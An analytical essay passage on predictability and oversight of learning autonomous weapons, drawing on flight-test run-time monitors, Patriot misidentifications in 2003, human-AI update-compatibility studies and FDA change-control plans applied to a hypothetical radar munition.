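The X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is a more cautious arrangement. In December 2022, software agents produced by machine learning began flying it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023, it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA said in April 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

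DARPA describes people changing the software between flights, not an agent changing itself during one. This lets engineers examine the agent before take-off and know that it will not change during the flight. Its choices in a dogfight may still be hard to anticipate, because the opponent is trying to force it into mistakes.

The record is too short to show that the pilots were unnecessary. By the formula used earlier for trials without a failure, even 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible with a need to intervene on about one flight in eight. That formula also assumes that the software stays the same, and here it kept changing. The pilots were also part of the safety arrangement, since they could recognise a problem that they had not specified beforehand. A munition has no one on board who can do this.

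### How a monitor takes over

A run-time monitor automates part of a safety pilot's job. It is a simple program, separate from the learning software, that checks the system while it runs and switches to a trusted fallback when necessary. The F-15 had several, which *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes in detail.

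The neural network ran on a single research computer with no backup. The engineers mainly feared a "hardover", a fault that would command a control surface to move fast and stay there. So they put the monitors in the aircraft's established flight computers, where the network could not affect them. One monitor checked that the aircraft stayed between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, and within limits on its angles, rotation rates and accelerations. If any measurement was outside its limit, the monitor disconnected the network and left the conventional controller to fly the aircraft.

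This was too late for a hardover. When the engineers inserted one in pitch, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor did not react because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit. The engineers considered both responses unacceptable.

They added what they called a floating limiter, which watched the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It worked in this way:

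1. It places a window, with an upper and a lower edge, around the network's current command.
2. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
3. The window follows the command, but only slowly. A command that keeps pushing in one direction catches up with the edge, and the limiter holds it there.
4. At that point the limiter also tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
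5. If the command is still pushing after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnects the network.

With the floating limiter, the same pitch hardover produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

The monitor must take over early enough for the fallback to keep the aircraft within its limits. For example, a drone that must stay above 1,000 metres might be descending at 100 metres per second. If the monitor and fallback need half a second to react, the drone loses 50 metres in that time. If the fallback can then reduce the rate of descent by 20 metres per second every second, levelling out takes another 100²/(2 × 20) = 250 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at 1,300 metres or higher. If it waits until 1,000 metres, the drone will drop below the limit even though every part is working correctly.

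The monitor guarantees that the drone stays above 1,000 metres whatever the learning software commands. Nobody has to understand the software, predict its next command or know its history. The same floor applies to two drones even if their networks have become completely different. This is the best answer engineering has to the problem of diverging copies, but the guarantee holds only if the altimeter is right, the switch works, and the fallback can recover from any state in which it takes over.

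The last assumption is somewhat doubtful. In the F-15 tests of the canard failure, pilots flew each level of failure without the network before they flew it with the network on, so they knew that the conventional controller would cope if the monitor disconnected the network. The guarantee therefore covered only failures in which the aircraft could fly without learning. After worse damage, the aircraft might be unable to stay in the air without the network, and switching the network off would be fatal.

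Monitors can also intervene when they should not. Larson and colleagues found that the floating limiter sometimes disconnected the network moments after it was engaged, and they had to use different settings for different failures. The problem was more serious on the X-15, where a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope tripped whenever the yaw rate exceeded 20 degrees per second. About ten seconds into Adams's spin, it cut off a working gyroscope, which disabled the yaw damping, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

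### Why the same method cannot check for a lawful target

One might hope to put a similar monitor around the radar munition. It would check whether each target proposed by the learning classifier is lawful, and prevent the attack if it isn't.

Finding a fallback for the munition is fairly easy, but deciding when to use it is difficult. The munition can fly on, or destroy itself over open water. It doesn't have to recover from a spin first, and it can usually call off an attack as late as the last seconds of a dive. Holding fire is more dangerous with a ship's defensive gun, because the crew may die if it doesn't shoot at an incoming missile.

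An altitude monitor compares one measurement with one number, but no instrument measures whether an attack is lawful. Whether a radar is a military objective may depend on who is using it and for what, and a radar guiding missiles can transmit the same pulses as an identical one guiding fishing boats. Whether the attack would be proportionate depends on who is nearby and on how much losing the radar would help the attacker's wider operation, which may be changing a hundred kilometres away. A better seeker would measure the pulses more accurately but would not provide any of this information.

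The monitor also has no margin when it checks whether a target is lawful, because no value of the signal corresponds to "nearly unlawful". The drone passes through 1,300 metres on its way to 1,000, so the monitor gets a warning. But a target can become unlawful without any change that the munition can detect, for instance when an army hands a captured coastal radar back to the harbour authority.

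A designer could give the monitor its own classifier, trained to recognise civilian radars. This would help, but it would be a less independent check than an altimeter. An altimeter works on a different principle from the network it monitors, so the two are unlikely to fail together. Two classifiers that receive the same signals, and perhaps learned from the same recordings, may well make the same mistake. The engineers would also have to establish how often the monitor itself was wrong, as they already had to do for the network.

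A frozen copy of the munition's original classifier would be a more promising monitor. The munition would attack only if both the learning version and the frozen version scored a signal at 0.95 or above. At five o'clock the learning version scores the harbour radar at 0.96, but the frozen copy scores it at 0.90, so the munition flies on. Learning could then remove signals from the target profile but never add any. The engineers' tests would again describe every kind of signal that the munition could attack, and two munitions with different histories would have the same outer limit on what they could attack.

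This guarantees only that the tested software would also have accepted the target, not that the target is lawful. If the frozen copy gives a new model of weather radar a score of 0.97, it will not stop the attack. The arrangement is also a serious disadvantage for the armed force, because the munition can no longer learn to attack the enemy's new radars.

Limits on place and time remain the closest equivalent to an altitude floor, because a monitor can compare the munition's position with the boundary of its permitted area and its clock with a deadline. Even these checks depend on accurate instruments. If the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the munition may be outside the area while the monitor calculates that it is inside. The monitor also cannot distinguish a lawful strike from an unlawful one within the area, so people still have to make that judgement.

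## When the machine changes and its operator does not know: human-AI team experiments

People can better judge whether a strike inside the permitted area is lawful if they know when the munition's software tends to be wrong. They mostly learn this by using it, as drivers learn where their satnav makes mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, draws on a distinction between functional mental models, which represent how someone can use a system, and structural ones, which represent how the system works. Someone with only a functional model can use a machine very well, but an update can make that model false, even if the update makes the machine more accurate.

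### A better AI and a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a simple game. Workers recruited online had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or work out the answer alone. Workers lost more by accepting a wrong recommendation than they earned by accepting a right one. The AI's errors depended on visible features of the objects, so attentive workers could learn when not to trust it.

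Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate version. After a compatible update, the AI made mistakes only on kinds of objects it had got wrong before. After an incompatible update, it also made mistakes on objects workers had learned to trust it with, and the teams did worse even though the AI had improved. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the drop in performance precipitous and adds that performance returned to its earlier level as people adjusted their mental models.

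That recovery may not carry over to weapons, because the workers could soon see whether they had been right, while a crew whose munition dives onto something eighty kilometres away may never find out what it hit.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

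Suppose the old radar classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test signals right, and engineers can choose between two updates. The crew know which 100 signals the old version gets wrong. They check those with a camera, correct the classifier's answers, and accept its answers for the other 900. Before the update, the crew and the classifier together get all 1,000 right.

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
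| Old successes kept | 855 of 900 | 895 of 900 |
| Old errors corrected | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Accuracy of the classifier alone | 93% | 92% |
| Compatibility, *C* | 95% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy of crew and classifier together, if the crew's habits stay the same | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Update 1 raises the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 93% but lowers the team's from 100% to 95.5%, because the crew keep checking the same 100 signals and accept 45 new mistakes. A crew that knew nothing about the classifier and accepted every answer would have gained three percentage points. The update therefore harms the people who understood the old version best, and Hatherley likewise considers the problem most acute for users already familiar with a system and confident in it.

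The new accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the problem. A classifier that is 93% accurate makes 70 errors in 1,000 cases. *C* is 100% if the old version made the same 70 errors, but about 92% if it handled all 70 cases correctly. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

In the game, a person decided whether to accept each of the AI's answers, but nobody does this with an autonomous weapon. Its users apply what they know about the weapon when they choose where to send it, as the planners did when they kept munition A away from weather radars. They may also apply it later, if they can call off a dive. An incompatible update can mislead them at either point.

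### Patriot in 2003: misjudging software that did not learn

Crews can also misjudge a machine that never changes. During the 2003 war in Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

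As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them. The aircraft's electronic identification system did not reply to the battery's signal because of a fault its crew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had little other information about the airspace when they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The RAF inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds.

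The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot's software had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied how the Army had got into this position. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the operators' training never covered it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms.

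Patriot was good at its main job, missile defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, and Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

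Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries were therefore mistakes, but that is only about one mistake for every 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a crew that tracked 1,000 friendly aircraft would have had a 95% chance of seeing no mistaken engagement. If the rate had doubled, the chance would still have been 91%. People can learn an AI's faults from experience in a game where it is often wrong, but a Patriot crew could hardly have learned about this fault that way, so somebody had to tell them.

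The Army could have warned Patriot crews that the software might mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Because the software did not learn, that warning would have been as true in Kuwait as on the test range. If Patriot had adjusted its criteria every night, the warning might have been right on Monday and wrong by Thursday. A well-taught crew would then have been watching descending aircraft when the software had started to misclassify climbing ones. The Army's actual failure was that it did not pass on what it knew, but with learning software it could have passed on everything it knew and still left the crew misinformed.

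A Patriot that learned would also be harder to investigate. The RAF's investigators could examine the criteria and conclude that they should have been much narrower. If the Patriot had been learning, they would have needed a record of the criteria in force at 2.48 that morning.

### Notices of change

A crew could at least be told that the software has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how people interpret such news. Its 280 participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected moves they disagreed with. A program then replaced the agent with whichever of a set of pre-trained agents best matched the corrections. This happened five times.

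One group got only a text notice, and the new agent took over automatically. The others saw the old and new agents side by side and could reject the new one. Some saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on a board where the agents' scores differed most.

When the new agent was worse on average across all the boards, people who had watched the board of greatest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who had watched the board they had corrected were right only 42% of the time, worse than chance, even though the researchers had told them that an update could do harm. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so asking crews whether a briefing was helpful would not show whether it had improved their choices.

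The group that got only a notice could not reject anything, so the experiment does not show how well they would have judged. Their final agents scored 8.11 on average, compared with 9.77 for the group that saw the greatest differences.

The participants were not soldiers and the grid was simplified, but the result suggests how to brief a crew after an overnight update. It would be better to run the old and new versions on every stored recording and show the crew the signals on which the results differ, starting with those whose scores have crossed 0.95. Engineers would naturally replay the new enemy radar that prompted the update and let the crew see the munition recognise it, but that kind of demonstration misled people in the experiment. A computer could find the differences before take-off, but it would miss any signal that nobody had recorded, such as a harbour radar.

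*Update Opacity* (2026) argues that users need access only to "materially relevant" changes, but that these can occur outside the model, in recalibration, new displays and altered oversight procedures. This seems right for weapons. If someone lowered the munition's attack threshold from 0.95 to 0.89, the harbour radar's score of 0.90 would become high enough for an attack, even though none of the model's parameters had changed.

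Hatherley is sceptical about "update cards", short documents listing what has changed in a new version, because they describe a model's general characteristics, which may not help with a particular decision, and become impractical if the model changes every other day. A munition could send update cards only over a working data link. An operator watching six munitions that each updated every ten minutes would get 36 cards an hour, about changes that no engineer had examined.

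Puscas describes a more selective approach, in which the interface tracks what the system has learned and requests the operator's help when the system's confidence is low. The operator would get fewer messages, but this would not have saved the harbour radar, because the updated munition scored it at 0.96, too high to trigger a request for help.

### Explanations on the display

An explanation might help an operator who does not know about the update spot a bad identification, but the evidence is mixed. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explaining individual predictions did not help people judge when to trust a model, and did not make their joint decisions more accurate. An earlier study by Lai and Tan had found a benefit, but its AI was much better than its human participants, so anything that made them trust it more would have improved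 the results. An armed force cannot assume that its system is much better than its operators, especially just after an update.

Hatherley's more basic objection is that ordinary explanations cover only the current version. The display might highlight the harbour radar's short pulses as the reason for its score of 0.96, but it would not show that the same radar would have scored 0.90 at noon, or why the score had changed. Even experts cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity". Explanations that compared the two versions would address this problem directly, but there has been little research on producing them. They would also be only approximations, and would give the operator more to read.

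This may look like a double standard, since people also change their minds without announcing it, but Hatherley replies that one can ask a person for reasons. If a human spotter called a radar civilian at noon and military at five, the commander could radio to ask what had changed. Software that engineers can read, such as a library of stored signals, would remove much of the difficulty, and Hatherley thinks it may often be the best choice where the stakes are high.

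A simpler substitute is to show both scores, "0.96 now, 0.90 at launch", using a frozen copy of the original classifier. The scores would not explain the identification, but they would show the operator that it depends on something learned since launch, and they could be displayed during a flight if the link held. The operator would still have to decide how to respond. Puscas points out that a single percentage is already hard to interpret, and two that disagree are harder still, particularly in ten seconds. Puscas also warns that explanations can reinforce a wrong mental model, persuade people when they ought to check further, and add to the workload in intense combat.

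### Retraining the crew

Puscas writes that people who work with learning systems must cope with "three moving parts": their own mental models, the facts on the ground, and the AI model. Between missions, an armed force can freeze the AI model while it trains the crew. Even then, teaching the crew how the system will change is hard, because the system learns differently in training and in the field.

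Patriot offers some evidence of how hard it is to retrain operators. After the 2003 war, the Army prepared a large software upgrade to fix many of the faults the war had exposed, reorganised the command post, and trained a unit for months before testing the result in 2006. Hawley's team observed the training. The unit completed the scheduled events but did not meet the performance objectives, and in the test itself, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley blames poor training methods and standards, so this does not prove that retraining cannot work. But this was a single planned update, written by engineers and known to everyone involved, whereas a munition that retrained itself every night would require similar operator training every morning.

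Informal practice might be quicker. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that some people tested an AI partner on moves with seemingly obvious answers before deciding how to work with it, and recommended giving users low-risk opportunities to do this. A crew could spend an hour before take-off testing the new version on signals they know well. This would reveal large changes but probably miss rare failures. If a munition fails once in 100 uses, ten practice runs have about a 90% chance of showing no failure.

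People may also fail to revise their expectations after seeing new evidence. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) tries to distinguish this inertia from learning, using data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They had only ten trials on each task, but the crew of an expendable munition gets even fewer with any one version.

The ICRC holds that a supervisor needs situational awareness, enough time, and a means of intervening. An abort button provides the means, but once the munition is in the air, the crew cannot relearn how it treats signals.

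### Updates that preserve old successes

The remaining remedy is to change the machine in ways that keep the crew's knowledge true. Bansal and colleagues propose training the new version with an extra penalty for new errors, meaning mistakes on cases that the old version got right. In a simplified form, the training program minimises

(all errors) + λ × (new errors)

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. With λ at 0, Update 1 wins, with 70 errors against 80. With λ at 1, its cost is 70 + 45 = 115, against 80 + 5 = 85 for Update 2, so the program prefers the less accurate classifier that the crew already understand.

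Hatherley points out that more compatible updates usually bring smaller improvements. Update 2 corrects only 25 of the old version's 100 errors. If those errors involve the enemy's new radars, an armed force may prefer to accept Update 1 and retrain the crew. The score also weights all lost successes equally. Update 2 loses only five, but they could be five civilian radars that the old version left alone. Engineers could calculate *C* separately for civilian signals and accept only updates that score 100%.

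Small losses can also accumulate, as with the munition whose detection rate fell slightly after every flight. If each of fifty updates loses 1% of the remaining cases that the original version got right, and restores none, about 60% of them are left (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Engineers should therefore compare each update with the version the crew trained on. This comparison requires correct labels, which the signals a munition picks up in flight do not have. It also assumes that the right answers stay the same, but they can change, for example when a captured coastal radar returns to civilian use and should no longer be classified as a target.

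Even so, this remedy works better than the others after activation, because it does not require anyone to read a message or attend a course. A program on board could test each update against labelled recordings and reject any update that misclassified a recording the previous version had classified correctly. The harbour radar would still be at risk if it was not among the recordings. A frozen copy of the classifier, used as a monitor, would protect that radar. The crew's knowledge of what the munition will not attack would also stay accurate, though they would not know which military radars it had stopped recognising.

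The munition could also collect signals throughout its flight and learn from them only after landing. Engineers could then compare the old and new versions, brief the crew on the differences and let them practise before the next launch. But for the rest of that mission, the munition would fly with a classifier that had not been trained to recognise the enemy's newest radar. A ship's air-defence system has no break between flights, so its crew would have to schedule the update, preferably for a time when they did not expect an attack.

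## Changes approved in advance: the rule for medical devices, applied to a weapon

If the radar munition learns only after it lands, its engineers have time to compare the old and new versions and brief the crew. But somebody also has to approve the new version, and a full review would take much longer than a night. Makers of medical software have a similar problem. A company whose software reads lung scans wants to retrain it as more scans come in, but in the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

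Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes to a medical device before the company makes them. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), whose current version the FDA issued in August 2025, explains what a plan should contain. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan risks having its device seized.

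When the FDA authorises a plan, the new version of the software does not exist yet, so reviewers examine the limits on what it could become. This is the strongest argument that bounded learning could count as predictable. The user of a munition would not need to know what it was going to learn if they knew well enough how far learning could change it.

### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The FDA wants this list to be short and every change on it to be testable. A company might plan to retrain its software on data from more patients of the same kind, accept images from another make of camera, or tune it for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

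The next part, the modification protocol, describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company keeps the test data away from the developers and should generally collect it at sites other than those used for the training data. It also sets the pass marks in advance. If the new version misses a pass mark and the company cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the change.

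The protocol should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one. That would catch the munition whose detection rate fell slightly after every flight. The FDA also asks whether a company has criteria for going back to an earlier version and, if it reuses test data, how it will stop its developers from learning too much about those data.

Finally, the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, and then of all the changes together. For example, one update to the two-parameter radar classifier might raise the parameter for short pulses, lifting the harbour radar's score from 0.90 to 0.93. Another might have the same effect by raising the parameter for closely spaced pulses. Either update alone would leave the score below the attack threshold of 0.95, but both together would raise it to 0.96.

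One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided that it still detects instability about as well as the original device did, within a margin fixed beforehand. A version that meets those conditions can be used immediately. In another scenario, the company finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan does not cover this ability or include a test for it, so the company must apply again before advertising it. Similarly, if a munition unexpectedly became good at finding communications jammers, attacking them might be useful and lawful, but nobody would have approved it.

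### Changes that the software makes by itself

In all these examples, people could inspect the new version before its release. The guidance also covers automatic changes, which software makes without human review or decision. The plan must specify whether its changes are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The frequency can range from once a year or less to continuously.

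The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic changes. It notes that such changes add complexity, suggests that companies limit the range of automatic updates, and advises them to discuss their plans with the agency early. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August 2025 version still covers automatic changes and changes that differ from one device to another.

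So far, this possibility is mostly theoretical. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024, citing FDA official Jessica Paulsen, that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues wrote in *AEGIS* in October 2026 that AI devices on the market were still generally locked, the medical term for frozen. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The medical rule is therefore a good precedent for approving engineers' updates in advance, but a much weaker one for a device that updates itself.

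Even plans for engineers' updates are uncommon. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Only 74% of the plans reported how users would learn of a change, which is worrying because people can badly misjudge a system that has changed without their knowledge. Plans may be becoming more common. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of the 86 authorisations from April to June 2026 referred to one.

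### A lung-scan classifier that changed under its plan

Fibresolve, a program that analyses chest scans, helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from other lung diseases. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the program uses the first version instead.

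*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The second version found 44.6% of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0% for the first, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by ten percentage points or more, and the second version easily met that requirement.

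The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients and disagreed on the other ten. The percentages imply that the first version misclassified 78 patients and the second 72. Given the ten disagreements, the update must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The second version was therefore right on 220 of the 222 patients that the first had classified correctly, a score of 99.1% on the compatibility measure that Bansal and colleagues proposed. A doctor who knew the first version well would have had little to relearn.

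This is encouraging evidence that a plan can work, but it comes partly from IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve. Engineers designed the change and trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one, so Fibresolve did not learn from its own use. The ten-point margin was also generous. In a large enough trial, the new version could have passed even if it found only 32% of patients with the disease instead of 41%, a drop of more than a fifth.

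### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale, whenever someone substantially modifies the system. But for systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

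*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet creates an equivalent of the FDA's plan. The exception explicitly covers systems that learn in use, but it provides less detail than the American guidance on how to keep their learning within limits. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices would apply from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

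None of this would bind the maker of the radar munition, because the Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

European aviation regulation is more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before approval but excludes learning in service. It offers manufacturers no accepted method for showing that a neural network like the F-15's would be safe in an airliner.

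China's medical regulator goes further and forbids adaptive learning while a device is in use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the algorithm must be locked so that identical inputs produce identical results. If engineers retrain it on new data and its performance changes by a statistically significant amount, they must resubmit it to the regulator. The paper concludes that learning in use would very probably trigger this requirement, which makes sense because a company would have little reason to use learning that had no measurable effect.

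### Five limits for the radar munition

A plan for the munition could set these limits:

1. **What may change.** Learning may adjust only the parameters that score radar signals. It may not touch the attack threshold, the permitted area, the time limit, the no-strike list or the program that enforces these limits. The munition's purpose stays the same, which is to attack air-defence radars.
2. **How far.** The updated classifier may give a different answer from the tested one on at most 2% of signals. It may not start classifying any recorded civilian radar as a target.
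3. **When.** The software may change only on the ground between flights, and the crew must have time to learn what has changed.
4. **From what data.** The munition may train only on signals that analysts have identified from some other source, such as photographs of the transmitter. It may not train on its own guesses.
5. **After what check.** The new version must pass a test on labelled recordings that played no part in its training, with the original and the latest versions as comparisons. If it fails, the munition flies with the version it already has.

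The limit on change applies to the classifier's answers rather than its parameters, because an X-15 crashed despite limits on the parameters of its adaptive flight controller.

With all five limits in place, the munition would learn much as Fibresolve's plan allows, except that its own software would do the retraining. If the armed force dropped the limit on timing and let the munition update itself in flight, it would lose the crew's briefing. It would also have to drop the limit on data, because no analyst could identify the new signals in time. The check could still run on board, but only with recordings made before the launch.

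### How agreement with a tested version limits errors

Suppose engineers have established that the tested classifier gets at most 1% of signals wrong, and that the updated one disagrees with it on at most 2% of signals from the same conditions. The updated classifier then gets at most 3% wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, either the tested classifier gives the same wrong answer, which happens with at most 1% of signals, or the two disagree, which happens with at most 2%. In symbols,

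P(update wrong) ≤ P(tested version wrong) + P(versions disagree) ≤ 1% + 2% = 3%

This is a worst case, in which every disagreement is a new mistake. For Fibresolve's 300 patients, the same sum gives 26% + 3.3%, or about 29%. The second version actually got 24% wrong, because most of the disagreements were corrections.

Engineers estimate both percentages from samples. If the tested classifier gets 300 labelled signals right in a row, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 1%. If the two versions disagree on 170 of 10,000 recordings, they can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 2%. Each conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The 3% limit therefore holds with at least 90% confidence, even if the tests are not independent. For 95% confidence overall, engineers could require 97.5%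 for each conclusion.

A computer can compare the two versions without labels by running both on the same recordings and counting how often their answers differ. Nobody has to know what the transmitters really were. This is useful for a weapon that has plenty of signals but hardly any correct labels. The munition could even make the comparison in flight, using signals held back from training.

The engineers would have to compare every update with the tested version. If fifty successive updates each disagreed with the one before on 2% of signals, the last could disagree with the tested version on all of them. If every update stays within 2% of the tested version, the 3% limit applies to all fifty. But the engineers would need more confidence in each comparison. With 99.9% confidence in each, the chance of at least one false conclusion among the fifty is at most 5%. A limit of 150 disagreements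 in 10,000 fresh recordings would be strict enough.

This is a form of technical predictability. Nobody has to understand what the network learned, and the guarantee covers versions that do not exist yet. It also answers the objection that learning makes all earlier test results worthless, because tests of the original version still help establish a limit on the errors of later versions.

This limit restricts the number of errors, but not their kind. If one signal in 500 comes from a harbour radar, an update could misclassify every harbour radar on the coast as an air-defence radar and use only 0.2 of its 2 percentage points. The tested version's errors might all involve one model of weather radar, like munition A's, while the new errors could be scattered, like munition B's. Counting disagreements separately for civilian radars would help, but only for radars that had been recorded.

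The percentages also apply to each signal separately, so a munition that picks up 200 signals on a flight would make two mistakes on average with an error rate of 1%, and six with a rate of 3%. In many of these cases it would miss an air-defence radar, which harms nobody on the ground, but six mistakes are a lot for a munition carrying a warhead. An armed force would probably want much lower limits than those in this example, and would therefore need much larger tests.

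The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Along a different coast, the tested version might get 1% of signals wrong, or 15%. The munition could still measure how often the two versions disagreed there, but it would be adding that figure to an unknown error rate for the tested version.

An alarm for changed conditions would be useful, and Afdideh and colleagues tested one on hospital data. Their program compares measurements from a new batch of patients with those from the hospital where the model learned. At the lower of its alarm levels, it gave no false alarms for patients from the same hospital, but it needed batches of about 500 to detect patients from another hospital every time. A munition over a quiet coast might not pick up that many signals in a whole flight. The program also detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss a change in what the same inputs mean. For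 example, a captured coastal radar that returns to civilian use still emits the same signal.

### Tight limits and loose limits

If the update disagrees with the tested version on at most 2% of signals, its error rate can neither rise nor fall by more than two percentage points. Under the original test conditions there was little to gain anyway, since the tested version was already right at least 99% of the time. Learning is most valuable when conditions have changed, and a tight limit then prevents most of the improvement.

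Suppose the enemy brings in a new air-defence radar that accounts for 10% of the signals along the coast, and the tested version misses it every time. An update that recognised the radar every time would disagree with the tested version on at least 10% of signals. Under the 2% limit, the updated munition could recognise the radar at most a fifth of the time.

The engineers could raise the limit to 10%, which would allow the useful update. But it would also allow an update that learns nothing about the new radar and makes new mistakes on 10% of the signals, including civilian ones. The tested version now gets about 11% of signals wrong, counting its ordinary errors and the new radar, so the limit would guarantee only that the updated version gets no more than about 21% wrong.

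Better data can ease this dilemma. If analysts have identified recordings of the new radar, the plan can allow any amount of disagreement on those recordings and keep the 2% limit, or a stricter one, for everything else. But analysts need time and a second source of information to identify the recordings, so this works between missions and not during a flight. It is also close to ordinary retraining by engineers.

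Another way to loosen the rule is to allow a response between accepting and rejecting an update. Afdideh and colleagues built a system that decides whether to release a retrained model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first version detected 72.3% of cases. The system sends an update to a doctor for review if its detection rate is more than 1.5 percentage points lower than that, and rejects it if the rate is below 65%. In one trial, an update that detected 70.2% of cases went to a doctor. For the munition, small changes could go through automatically overnight while larger ones waited for an engineer. No one can review doubtful updates in flight, so the designers would have to decide whether the munition should accept or reject them.

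The dilemma is therefore hard to escape when a weapon learns in flight. For example, the frozen copy that vetoes new targets keeps the test results valid only because it is the strictest limit on new attacks.

### Feedback and enemies

The companies that follow these plans can find out when their software is wrong. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues knew which of their 300 patients had the disease because teams of specialists had discussed every case and surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of them. But a munition destroys itself on the radar it attacks, and the evidence of what that radar was for may be in enemy-held territory. People may never find out about the air-defence radars it wrongly ignored. An armed force could work out some of this from satellite pictures and intercepted messages, but slowly and for only some strikes.

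Feedback on medical devices is also incomplete. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of harmful incidents does not capture gradual declines in performance, because they are not reportable incidents. A munition's mission log would have the same weakness if it recorded only malfunctions.

Fibresolve also differs in that it only assists a doctor, who has other evidence about the patient and can disagree with its result. An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone checking its decision first. The FDA is also independent of the company that wants to sell the device, whereas a state generally reviews its own weapons. A ministry that wrote a change plan for its munition would usually also approve the plan and judge whether anyone had broken it.

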